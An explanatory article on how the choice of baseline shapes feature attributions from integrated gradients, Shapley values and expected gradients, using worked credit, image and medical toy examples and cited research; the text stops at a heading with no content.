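# What counts as a neutral baseline in feature attribution explanations

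## How a baseline enters a feature attribution

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine learning model by giving each feature of the input (a pixel in an image, a word in a sentence, an applicant's income) a number that measures how far it moved the output up or down. Engineers and users consult attributions to learn why a network labelled a photograph "goldfinch", or why a lender's model turned somebody down. Most attribution methods compare the input with a baseline, which is another input that stands for the absence of the features. Writers on the subject generally want the baseline to be neutral, but they disagree about what that means. This matters because the baseline can determine whether a feature counts for the outcome, against it or not at all.

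A small invented credit model shows where the comparison comes in. A lender scores applicants by the formula f = 3·income − 2·debts, with both quantities in some convenient unit. An applicant with income 4 and debts 3 scores 12 − 6 = 6. Multiplying her income by its coefficient gives a contribution of 3 × 4 = 12. Now suppose the lender's database stores income minus 5, so that her recorded income is −1 and the formula becomes 3·income − 2·debts + 15. Every applicant gets the same score as before, but coefficient times value is now −3 because the zero of the income scale has moved. The 12 is how much her income adds to the score compared with an income of zero, and the −3 is how much it adds compared with an income of five.

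Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, require that a feature's attribution not depend on the feature's zero point or unit. A temperature should therefore get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Methods meet this requirement by specifying the comparison value and converting it along with the input.

The gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in each feature, can be computed without a baseline, but it doesn't show what this applicant's income did for her score. For the credit model, the gradient is 3 for income and −2 for debts for every applicant, so it describes only the formula's sensitivity. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, judge methods that rely on plain gradients unsuitable for measuring individual effects for this reason.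 In neural networks, the gradient can also be zero for a feature that determines the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives x no credit, although the output depends on nothing else. A popular fix is to multiply the gradient by the input, but Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that this implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros.

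### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients on the way from the baseline to the input instead of taking the gradient at the input alone. For feature i the attribution is

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where f is the model, x the input under explanation and x′ the baseline. The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a blend of the two. At α = 0 it is the baseline, at α = 1 it is the input, and in between it runs along the straight line that joins them. If x is a photograph and x′ a black image, the blends are the same photograph at rising brightness. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at one such blend, and the integral over α from 0 to 1 averages that slope over the whole line. The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the distance the feature travels; it comes from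 the chain rule, because a unit step in α moves feature i by exactly that much. The attribution is therefore an average slope times a distance.

The flat function above is no longer a problem. From a baseline of 0 to the input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output.

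The baseline enters the formula twice. It sets the distance between each feature's baseline value and its actual value, and the line along which the method samples the model's behaviour. A feature whose value equals its baseline value therefore receives an attribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on it.

### The Shapley value with one baseline

The other main family of methods uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a joint cost among the players who incurred it. Each player's share is the amount the total changes when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time. This works because a player can be left out of a coalition, whereas the credit formula can't produce a score without a number for income. Some early methods retrained the model without the missing features, but that requires a new model for every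 subset of features, and the attributions then describe the whole collection of models rather than the one being explained.

What fills the gap is a value function, written v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S count as present. The simplest choice uses a single baseline:

v(S) = f(features in S as in x, all others as in x′)

Rival value functions fill the gaps with values that tend to occur together with the present ones, a choice with its own consequences. Given some value function, the Shapley value of feature i among n features is

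φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

with the sum running over all sets S that do not contain i. The bracket is the change that feature i makes when it joins S. The fraction in front is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

For the credit applicant and the baseline (0, 0), four scores are enough to compute the attributions. The score is 0 when both features are at their baseline values, 12 when only income is changed to the applicant's value, −6 when only debts are changed, and 6 when both are. Adding income raises the score from 0 to 12 if it is added first and from −6 to 6 if it is added second, so its contribution is 12 in either order. The same calculation gives debts a contribution of −6.

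Integrated gradients produces the same two numbers here, and *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) explains why. When a model is a sum of separate differentiable functions, one per feature, the two methods agree for every input and every baseline. They can differ when features interact. Suppose the model returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients attributes the whole increase of 1 to x₁. In the Shapley calculation, changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets ½. The choice of method is therefore separate from the choice of baseline, and only the baseline makes a difference for the credit model.

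### Completeness

Both methods have a property that most papers call completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues call it summation-to-delta, and Sundararajan and Najmi call it efficiency. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a closely related property, local accuracy, in which the attributions plus a constant starting value equal the output.

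Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give attributions that sum to f(x) − f(x′). For integrated gradients, each small step along the line from x′ to x changes the output by the sum, over all features, of slope times distance moved. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these changes add up to f(x) − f(x′), which requires the model to be differentiable almost everywhere, as ordinary deep networks are. Each feature's attribution is its part of that total. For the Shapley value, suppose the features are added one at a time in any order. The first feature moves the output from v(∅) to some intermediate value, the next starts from that value, and so on until all features are present. When the changes are summed, the intermediate values cancel, leaving f(x) − f(x′). Every order gives this total, so the average over orders does too.

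Neither proof places any condition on x′. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) states that the theorem holds for any baseline, which includes one unrelated to the input. Completeness is useful for catching calculation errors. Computers replace the integral with a finite sum, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the total and take more steps if it is off; they found that between 20 and 300 steps usually bring it within 5 per cent. A badly chosen baseline can pass the same check. Sundararajan and Najmi partly acknowledge this when they describe completeness as part of the framing of the attribution problem, in which one has decided to apportion the difference f(x) − f(x′), and that difference changes with the baseline.

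### One applicant, three baselines

For a linear model like the lender's, each feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value. The income attribution is 3 × (4 − baseline income), and the debts attribution is −2 × (3 − baseline debts). Suppose the average applicant has income 5 and debts 2, and the lender approves anyone who scores 8 or more. There are then three natural baselines: a form with zeros for both entries, the average applicant, and an applicant with income 4 and debts 2, who scores exactly 8.

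| Baseline (income, debts) | Score at baseline | Income | Debts | Sum of attributions | 6 minus score at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank form (0, 0) | 0 | +12 | −6 | +6 | +6 |
| Average applicant (5, 2) | 11 | −3 | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Pass-mark applicant (4, 2) | 8 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The last two columns must agree in every row, and they do. The income column changes with the baseline. Compared with the blank form, income is what counts most in the applicant's favor. Compared with the average applicant, it counts against her, and more than her debts do. Compared with the pass-mark applicant, it contributes nothing, and her debts account for the whole shortfall. Her debts count against her in every row, but only because all three baselines have fewer debts than she does. With a baseline that has debts of 4, they would contribute +2 in her favor.

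None of these rows contains an error. The model, the applicant and the method are the same in each, but someone advising her on how to get the loan would give different advice depending on which row they saw.

Koenen and Wright found the same effect in a trained network. They generated data from the equation Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, in which X₁ varies around 0 and X₂ around 2, trained a network on 2,000 cases and ran integrated gradients on 1,000 more. With a baseline of zeros, X₂ gets large positive attributions, about 2 on average if the network has learned the equation perfectly. With the feature averages as baseline, the attributions of X₂ centre on zero. The attributions of X₁ hardly change, since its average is already zero. X₂ therefore looks more important than X₁ only under the zero baseline, although both have the same coefficient in the equation. Because the data are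 artificial, the correct attributions under each baseline are known in advance, and the network's attributions matched them.

The two authors also argue that much of the well-known disagreement between attribution methods comes more from differences in how the methods measure effects than from differences in their quality. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues similarly that methods based on Shapley values differ because each compares the input with a different reference distribution, which is a weighted set of baselines that the method averages over. The credit example at least shows that methods can disagree in this way without any of them being faulty.

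### What "neutral" refers to

If completeness cannot pick out a baseline, the usual candidate for a criterion is neutrality. Shrikumar and colleagues speak of a "default or 'neutral' input". Sundararajan and colleagues draw the idea from how people assign blame. People blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the absence of the cause. They say that most deep networks have a natural baseline at which "the prediction is neutral", and for object recognition they name the black image.

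That step conflates two criteria, whether an image looks empty to people and whether the model's prediction for it is neutral. A black image suggests absence because people see nothing in it. The network might still make a particular prediction for that image, and finding out requires checking its output.

The paper's more practical advice combines both criteria without clearly separating them. Sundararajan and colleagues first recommend a baseline with a score near zero, which could refer to a logit or a probability. A classifier typically computes a number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, it needs only one logit, the logarithm of the odds, so a logit of 0 means a probability of one half and a logit of −4.6 means about 1 per cent. The paper defines the model's output as lying between 0 and 1, so "near zero"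 means a near-zero probability. This is convenient because if f(x′) is near zero, the attributions add up to roughly the output itself, and the reader can ignore the baseline. But it is odd to call a baseline neutral when its near-zero probability of "goldfinch" is a confident prediction that the picture shows no goldfinch.

In the lender's model, let the logit of approval be the score minus 8. Subtracting a constant doesn't change any attribution of the score. The blank form then has an approval probability of about 0.0003, so it passes the near-zero test, while the pass-mark applicant has a logit of zero and a probability of one half. Someone who requires a near-zero probability will therefore choose the blank form as the baseline and count the income of the applicant being explained in her favor. Someone who requires a zero logit will choose the pass-mark applicant and give that income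 no credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues also saw that a low score is not enough. An attacker can make a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope so that the image scores zero for "elephant". If that image were used as a baseline, it would leave traces of its own in the attributions. They therefore also ask for "a complete absence of signal", and they defend the black image on the grounds that humans would intuitively see it that way. For text, however, their baseline replaces the vector of numbers that represents each word with zeros. No text corresponds to those zeros, so no reader could find the baseline blank. They defend it by saying that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, which is again a claim about the network, whereas their defence of the black image relies on human judgment.

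The third referent is the dataset. Lundberg and Lee start their attributions from the model's average output over the data, which they describe as the prediction one would make without knowing any features. For a linear model with independent features, their formula multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its average, which is how the average applicant's row was calculated. Shrikumar and colleagues had already used different referents within one paper. For handwritten digits they used an all-zero image, because the pictures have that background, and for DNA sequences they used the expected frequencies of the four letters. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) instead defines neutrality by the model's output. It chooses a baseline whose output is the value at which a decision-maker's choice would flip, though many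 inputs can produce that output.

An input may be neutral because it looks blank to a person, because it is typical of the dataset, or because the model's output for it favours no decision. In the credit example, no baseline meets more than one of these criteria. The blank form scores eight points below the pass mark and resembles no ordinary applicant. The average applicant scores three points above the pass mark. The applicant at the pass mark has a below-average income and a form with both boxes filled in.

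## Baselines that look blank to people

Someone who blames icy steps for a fall is comparing it with what would have happened on dry steps. Sundararajan and colleagues base their argument for using a baseline on this habit. They cite no psychological research for it, but the habit is familiar, and it gives a reason to prefer baselines that look blank to people. To understand what a feature did, a reader has to imagine it missing, and a black photograph or an empty form is easy to imagine.

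Sundararajan and Taly (2018) point out in *A Note about*, a reply to critics of integrated gradients, that people view image attributions as a heat map laid out like the picture rather than as numbers. A baseline with content of its own can leave marks on that map that match nothing in the picture, and the viewer can't tell which marks those are. With a truly empty baseline, whatever shows up on the map should come from the picture.

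Blank baselines also have a practical advantage. The applicant's income counted for +12, −3 or 0 depending on the baseline, so a lender who picks the baseline afterwards can choose which figure to report. A lender and a regulator can look at a blank form and agree to use it before anyone has trained a model, and they can keep it when the lender retrains. If the baseline is instead an applicant at the pass mark, it may change with every new version of the model.

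However, the icy steps example supports a blank baseline less firmly than it seems to. Someone who imagines the steps without ice replaces the ice with dry stone and leaves the staircase and the shoes unchanged, whereas a black image removes the object, its background and the light all at once. The intuition is that the comparison case should lack the cause, and such a case need not look blank.

### The usual blanks

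A black image represents the absence of light and therefore of objects. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an image of pure noise also contains no objects, but they find that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. The zero vector applies the same idea to data without colour. In their translation example, they set all word vectors to zero and kept only the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

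An array of zeros does not always represent a black image. Engineers often subtract the average colour of a large photo collection from every picture before the network receives it, as Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) did for photographs of skin lesions in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*. An array of zeros then represents a flat, greyish picture. Grey can also be justified as a baseline because it lies in the middle of the brightness range.

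*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares four further candidates:

- A blurred copy removes detail and keeps the broad distribution of light. This matches the experience of seeing something too indistinctly to recognise it.
- Uniform noise gives each pixel a random value from the valid range, so no pixel reveals anything about its neighbours.
- Gaussian noise adds random deviations to the picture itself. With small deviations the result is a grainy copy of the photograph, and only with very large ones does it approach uniform noise.
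- The farthest valid image moves every pixel to whichever end of the range is farther away, so that no pixel keeps its value.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, still lists mostly the same alternatives and says that the absence of an object is hard to define explicitly.

In text, a padding token and a mask token both look blank to people, but they represent different kinds of absence. Language software uses padding tokens to fill short texts up to a common length, so padding means that there is no word in that position. Some language models are also trained on sentences in which a mask token hides certain words, so a mask means that there is a word but it is unknown. In "The film was not good", replacing "not" with padding suggests that the critic wrote no such word, which turns the sentence into praise. Replacing it with a mask leaves open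 whether the hidden word was "not" or "very".

### Why black pixels get no credit

The main formal objection to these baselines is that integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the feature's difference from its baseline value. A feature that equals its baseline value therefore gets no credit, and the credit for other features is scaled by how far they are from the baseline. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with a black baseline, the factor is 0.05 for a pixel of brightness 0.05 and 1 for a white pixel, so the darker pixel needs twenty times the average slope to receive the same credit.

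Switching to the Shapley value with a single baseline doesn't help, because adding a feature that already equals its baseline value changes nothing, whatever order the features are added in.

A toy beetle detector, for example, scores a picture by subtracting the brightness of the beetle from the brightness of the ground, so it responds to dark beetles on light ground. A picture with a white ground (brightness 1) and a black beetle (brightness 0) scores 1. Because the model is linear, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the same attributions.

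| Baseline (ground, beetle) | Score at baseline | Credit to ground | Credit to beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Grey (½, ½) | 0 | +½ | +½ |
| Farthest image (0, 1) | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| One draw of noise (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

Black, white and grey baselines all look empty and all score zero. Yet with a black baseline all the credit goes to the ground, with a white one it all goes to the beetle, and with a grey one each gets half. Requiring a baseline to look blank and have a neutral output would not determine which one to use here, because all three meet both conditions.

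Real networks behave in the same way. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a black beetle for which integrated gradients with a black baseline credits bright background pixels and leaves out the centre of the insect. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* demonstrates the effect with Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the label "killer whale". Readers can then choose a different colour from a segmented photograph as the baseline, and pixels of that colour drop out of the map even where they make up the main object. With any single-colour baseline, pixels of that colour get no credit.

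The same factor can make a map look more sensible than it is. Sundararajan and Taly found this when they re-examined a test by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who had used handwritten digits from the MNIST collection to compare attributions from a trained network with attributions from networks with randomised weights. Adebayo and colleagues found that the ranking of pixels, ignoring plus and minus signs, hardly changed, which suggested that the method depended little on what the network had learned. But nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST picture is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score exactly zero for any network, so most of the two rankings agreed automatically.

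When Sundararajan and Taly excluded the black pixels, the rank correlation fell sharply and levelled off at about 0.4. The remaining correlation came from the picture itself. For a network with random weights, the attributions amount to the picture multiplied by random numbers, and the absolute values of two such products have a correlation of about 0.42. When the signs were kept, the correlation dropped to zero. This answers that particular criticism of integrated gradients, but it is a problem for the argument that blank baselines suit human readers. An unsigned map of a digit shows the digit's outline because of the factor (x − x′), and a viewer may mistake that outline for something the network found.

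### When zero means absence

Defenders of the blank baseline can accept all of this without considering it a fault. They can argue that the baseline represents what is absent, and that an explanation should not give credit to absent features. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that Sundararajan and colleagues had acknowledged the zero attributions, and treats these attributions as central to what a baseline is.

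For some data, a feature that matches the baseline should get no credit. Suppose a spam filter counts words, and a message contains "lottery" twice and "invoice" not at all. With a baseline of zeros, "invoice" gets no credit, as it should in a list of the words that made the message look like spam. The chemistry model of Sundararajan and colleagues is similar. Its input is a table of features for a molecule's atoms and pairs of atoms, with a 1 in the column for each atom's type, so a row of zeros means that there is no atom. For one molecule, bonded pairs contributed 46 per cent of the score and all other pairs together −3 per cent, which a chemist can interpret without worrying about the zeros.

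A pixel is different, because a brightness of 0 is a measurement like any other. If an engineer stores every photograph as its negative and adjusts the network to match, the predictions stay the same, but the whale's black skin now has the value 1. A baseline of zeros now represents a white image, so the skin can receive credit. A word count of zero means the same thing however it is stored. The medical example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* has the same problem as the pixel. A patient with a blood sugar level of zero would be dying, but a baseline of zeros gives that level no importance when explaining why the model rates the patient as high-risk.

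Melanomas in skin photographs often contain very dark or black areas, which are a symptom, but a black baseline would give those pixels little or no credit. Margeloiu and colleagues used uniform noise as the baseline for the integrated-gradients maps they show.

The reply also rests on an unstated assumption that what is absent cannot be evidence. Black in an MNIST picture does mean that there is no ink, but a 3 differs from an 8 by the missing ink on its left side, and a network that has learned to tell them apart may well rely on that absence. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinical example. Doctors record the pressure along a patient's gullet during swallowing and view the recording as an image. One sign of disease is that the normal wave of pressure is missing. Low pressure appears as low intensity,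 so a baseline of zeros matches this sign, and the factor (x − x′) vanishes where the doctor most needs to look.

Their measurements qualify this argument, though. For each baseline, they computed how much of the total attribution fell outside the region marked as diseased. On the pressure recordings, the figure was 85 per cent for zeros, 88 for an image of all ones, 89 for a blurred copy and 92 for uniform noise, so zeros did slightly better than the other blanks on the data where, by this argument, they should fail. Zeros also did best among the blanks on brain scans, with 65 per cent against 81 to 84, while on chest X-rays the blurred copy did best, with 87 against 92 for zeros. The baseline that Geiger and colleagues propose, an artificially generated healthy version of the same recording, lowered the figure for the pressure recordings to between 72 and 75 per cent. A high figure doesn't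 prove that an attribution is wrong, because a network may also use signs outside the marked region. Still, these results don't support the idea that replacing zeros with a different blank solves the problem.

### What the alternatives repair and what they introduce

The simplest fix is to use two blank baselines. Kapishnikov and colleagues run integrated gradients once with a black baseline and once with a white one, so the beetle's dark pixels receive credit as well as the bright ones. They argue that this treats all pixels equally, because a pixel of brightness x is x away from black and 1 − x away from white, and these distances always add up to 1.

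Averaging the attributions from a black and a white baseline doesn't guarantee equal treatment of pixels, even though every pixel's distances to the two baselines add up to the same total. The attributions depend on signed differences, which are x for the black baseline and x − 1 for the white one, and the second is negative unless the pixel is white. In a linear model with slope w, the two attributions are wx and w(x − 1), and their average is w(x − ½). This is the attribution with a mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels get zero attribution, as black pixels do with a black baseline. In a deep network, the slopes along the paths from the two baselines usually differ, so the attributions may not cancel completely.

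With the farthest valid image as the baseline, no pixel has a zero factor, since every pixel lies at least half the range away from its baseline value. But this baseline is not blank. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* objects that such an image holds a lot of information about the original. Every dark pixel becomes white and every light one black, so a viewer could often still make out the whale in the resulting negative. In the table above, the black beetle on white ground is compared with a white beetle on black ground, and the attributions add up to 2, twice the picture's own score. The baseline also switches abruptly between white and black in the middle of the range. A pixel of 0.49 has a white baseline and a factor of −0.51, while a neighbour of 0.51 has a black one and a factor of +0.51. If the slopes are the same, these two pixels get opposite attributions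 even though they look identical.

A blurred copy is closer to what people mean by not seeing something, and there is also a theoretical argument for it. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, require that removing information from a picture never create new structure, such as a bright spot that wasn't there before. Under some symmetry and continuity conditions, Gaussian blur is the only smoothing operation that meets this requirement. They replace the straight-line path of integrated gradients with a sequence of increasingly blurred copies, and present this as eliminating the baseline. But the user still has to judge what counts as blank when choosing a maximum blur strong enough to leave no information.

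Blurred baselines favour fine detail. For example, a row of pixels across the beetle might have brightness 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours changes the outermost dark pixels to ⅓ but leaves the middle three at 0. Those three equal their baseline and get no credit, so the map shows the beetle's outline and leaves out its body. A wider blur changes pixels further in, but the same problem returns with larger objects. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) uses Gaussian blur to help construct a baseline, but keeps every feature at least a fixed distance from its value in the input. This prevents any feature from equalling its baseline, though someone has to choose the distance.

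The strength of the blur also decides which features count as absent. Xu and colleagues found that as they reduced σ, the width of the smoothing, the network's score for "maltese dog" rose mostly between σ = 3 and 0, while its score for "steel arch bridge" rose mostly between 6 and 3. A blur of σ = 3 therefore removes most of what the network uses to identify the dog's breed but leaves most of what it uses to identify the bridge, so the same setting can be a fair baseline for the first picture and a poor one for the second.

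Uniform noise avoids a bias towards any one colour or towards fine detail, but a single random image leaves gaps in the map wherever its pixels happen to be close to those of the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-tone pixel has a one in ten chance of being within 0.05 of its baseline value. In a greyscale picture with 10,000 such pixels, about a thousand therefore lose nearly all their weight, regardless of content. Kapishnikov and colleagues add that the map changes each time the user draws new noise. Noise can also create new bright and dark spots along the path. Xu and colleagues give an example in which they trace attributions outside the relevant parts of a photograph labelled "starfish" to such spots.

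Gaussian noise has a more basic weakness, because it is centred on the picture. The most likely baseline value for any pixel is close to the pixel's own value, where the factor x − x′ is smallest. With weak noise, f(x′) also tends to stay near f(x), so by completeness the attributions sum to almost nothing. To address the gaps that both kinds of noise leave, researchers usually draw many random images and average the attributions, which replaces the single baseline with a reference distribution.

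## Baselines taken from the dataset

Random noise is an odd choice for a reference distribution, since cameras don't produce such images and classifiers are seldom trained on them. The reference distribution can instead come from the dataset. Someone who hasn't seen a loan applicant's form would assume that her income is typical of applicants rather than zero, and the lender's records show what is typical. On this view, a missing feature is one whose value is unknown, and the neutral assumption is that it takes its usual values.

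This approach has several advantages over blanks. If the lender had to guess a score before opening the form, guessing the average would give the smallest mean squared error. The attributions also no longer depend on where a scale puts its zero, because the averages shift with the data when an engineer stores photographs as negatives or a lender records income minus 5. A patient's blood sugar is compared with that of other patients rather than with a level that would kill her. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds that anyone who trains a model on past cases already assumes that new cases come from the same distribution, so the training data can also supply the unknown values.

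### The mean input

The simplest version averages each feature over the dataset and uses the averages as a single baseline. The average applicant, with income 5 and debts 2, is one such baseline. According to *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), DeepSHAP, a Shapley-based method for neural networks, originally used the mean input as its only baseline.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the advantage of a mean baseline over zeros with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. They explain the model's output for a man. With a baseline of zeros, his gender gets an attribution of 0 if the database codes men as 0, and −10 if it codes them as 1, although the model's output is the same. With the mean baseline, his gender gets the same attribution under both codes, which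 is −5 if the data contain equal numbers of men and women.

The mean of the gender column is then one half, a value that nobody in the data has. This does no harm in a linear model. Comparing the man with each person in turn gives 0 for every man and −10 for every woman, which also averages to −5. A decision tree, however, may split on whether the code is at least 0.5, and it will then treat the mean baseline as a member of whichever sex has the code 1. If women have that code, gender gets no credit for any woman and the full difference between the sexes for every man. Swapping the codes reverses this, so the mean baseline loses the advantage it had in the linear model. The problem is worse for columns with more than two categories. If a database codes employed people as 1, retired people as 2 and unemployed people as 3, the mean of an employed person and an unemployed one is 2, the code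 for retired people.

Photographs have a similar problem. The pixel-by-pixel average of thousands of different pictures is a nearly uniform, greyish image. As Chen and colleagues observe, regions that resemble this image tend to get too little credit, as with any grey baseline.

One argument for the mean input is that it can stand in for the whole dataset and takes less computation. Sundararajan and Najmi note that for a linear model with independent features, it gives the same Shapley values as methods that use the full distribution. This is not guaranteed for trees and deep networks, whose output at the mean input may be far from their average output.

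### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average the attributions instead of the inputs. Their method, expected gradients, applies integrated gradients with many real inputs as baselines and takes the mean of the results. The formula is

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

where E stands for the average over baselines x′ drawn at random from the dataset and over values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the same as in integrated gradients. The difference is that α is now random too, so there is no need to compute a whole path for each baseline. The sampling procedure has three steps:

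1. Draw a real input x′ from the training data and a random α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at the blend x′ + α(x − x′) and multiply it, feature by feature, by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
3. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

A toy medical model shows how averaging attributions over a reference distribution differs from using the mean input as the baseline. Suppose a risk score equals (s − 5)², where s is blood sugar and 5 is a healthy level, so both low and high values raise the risk. The patient has a level of 5 and a score of 0. The reference distribution is two other patients with levels of 3 and 7, who both score 4. Their mean level is 5, so using the mean input as the baseline gives her blood sugar an attribution of zero. Integrated gradients gives −4 with either reference patient as the baseline, so the average is also −4. This answer is more sensible because her healthy level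 keeps her risk below theirs.

A single draw is much less exact and can give anything from −8 to 0. If the first draw is the patient with level 3 and α = 0.25, the blend is 3.5, the slope there is −3 and the distance is 2, which gives −6. If the second is the patient with level 7 and α = 0.75, the blend is 5.5, the slope is 1 and the distance is −2, which gives −2. These two draws happen to average −4.

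### The marginal value function

Shapley methods can use real inputs in the same way. To find the output when only the features in S count as present, one takes a row from the dataset, overwrites the features in S with the values from the input under explanation, and runs the model. Repeating this for m rows and averaging gives the marginal value function:

v(S) = (1/m) × Σⱼ f(features in S as in x, all others as in row j)

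This is the usual choice in SHAP, the software that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's paper. SHAP users call the m rows the background dataset. *RelShap* (2026) describes Kernel SHAP with default settings as the most widely deployed implementation. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values for any model by running it on many combinations of present and absent features and fitting a weighted regression to the outputs.

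Suppose the lender's background dataset contains three established customers with incomes and debts of (3, 1), (5, 2) and (7, 3). Their scores are 7, 11 and 15, so v is 11 when no feature is present. With only the applicant's income of 4 filled in, the three scores become 10, 8 and 6, and v is 8. With only her debts of 3 filled in, the scores become 3, 9 and 15, and v is 9. With both filled in, v is her own score, 6. Adding income lowers v by 3 whether it comes first (11 to 8) or second (9 to 6), so its Shapley value is −3. The same calculation gives debts a Shapley value of −2.

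One could also compute a separate set of Shapley values with each row as the single baseline, then average those sets. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* proves that this gives the same result as averaging v over the rows first. The two match because the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts weighted values of v.

The values for the absent features all come from the same row, which preserves the relations among them. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, two features are always either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. Over real rows the average output is ½. If the software drew each feature separately, half of the draws would mix a 0 with a 1, and the average would fall to ¼. The marginal value function still ignores the relation between absent and present features, so it can pair the applicant's income with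 debts that nobody with her income has. Conditional value functions are designed to avoid this.

### Completeness against an average

With a reference distribution, the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the distribution. Shapley values sum to f(x) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the average output over the background rows. For expected gradients, the attributions for each baseline x′ sum to f(x) − f(x′), and averaging over baselines replaces f(x′) with its mean. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes expected gradients as a way of splitting up this difference. In the lender's case, the attributions of −3 and −2 add up to −5, which is the output of 6 minus the average of 11.

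A reader therefore needs to know the average output to interpret the numbers. A positive total means that the output is above the average for the reference distribution, but not necessarily above the lender's pass mark.

### What averaging repairs and what it costs

A black pixel gets no credit from a black baseline, but if the baselines are a set of photographs, some will nearly always be lighter at that position, and those comparisons give the pixel credit. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) states more generally that averaging over baselines makes it less likely that a single one dominates the attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi present random baselines as the alternative when no single baseline is compelling.

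Averaging over baselines only partly fixes the problem for linear models. It gives the same result as using the mean of the baselines, just as averaging over black and white gave the same result as using mid-grey, so a feature at its average value still gets zero. If half of the other customers have an income of 2 and half have 6, comparing the applicant's income of 4 with the first half gives +6 and comparing it with the second half gives −6. These average to zero even though her income makes a large difference in each comparison, so the zero does not show that the lender ignores income.

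The zero correctly shows that her income neither raises nor lowers her score relative to the average customer. The software calculates the separate attributions before averaging them, so it could also show her their range, from −6 to +6, without computing any more attributions. But the averages alone, which are what completeness applies to, don't distinguish a feature with no effect from one whose effects cancel.

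Averaging also takes more computation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* finds that with the same number of samples, expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients, because its samples have to cover both the paths and the dataset. The paper concludes that it is subjective whether giving credit to every colour is worth the extra computation.

Kernel SHAP evaluates the model once for each pairing of a background row with a feature combination. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 100 rows and 1,024 combinations for a credit dataset, or about 100,000 model evaluations per borrower. Explaining 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. One shortcut for decision trees, described in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), is to count in advance how many background rows follow each pattern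 of branches, so the algorithm doesn't have to go through the whole background again for every person.

Using many references takes the most computation when engineers compute attributions during training to penalise undesirable ones, which was the original purpose of expected gradients. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) measured 1.12 seconds per training step for expected gradients with 32 reference images on an image network, compared with 0.0086 seconds for its own faster method. Expected gradients also used more than three times as much memory. Erion and colleagues found that one reference per step was enough in training because the errors average out over many steps, but a reliable explanation of a single decision needs more references.

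### When the reference population changes

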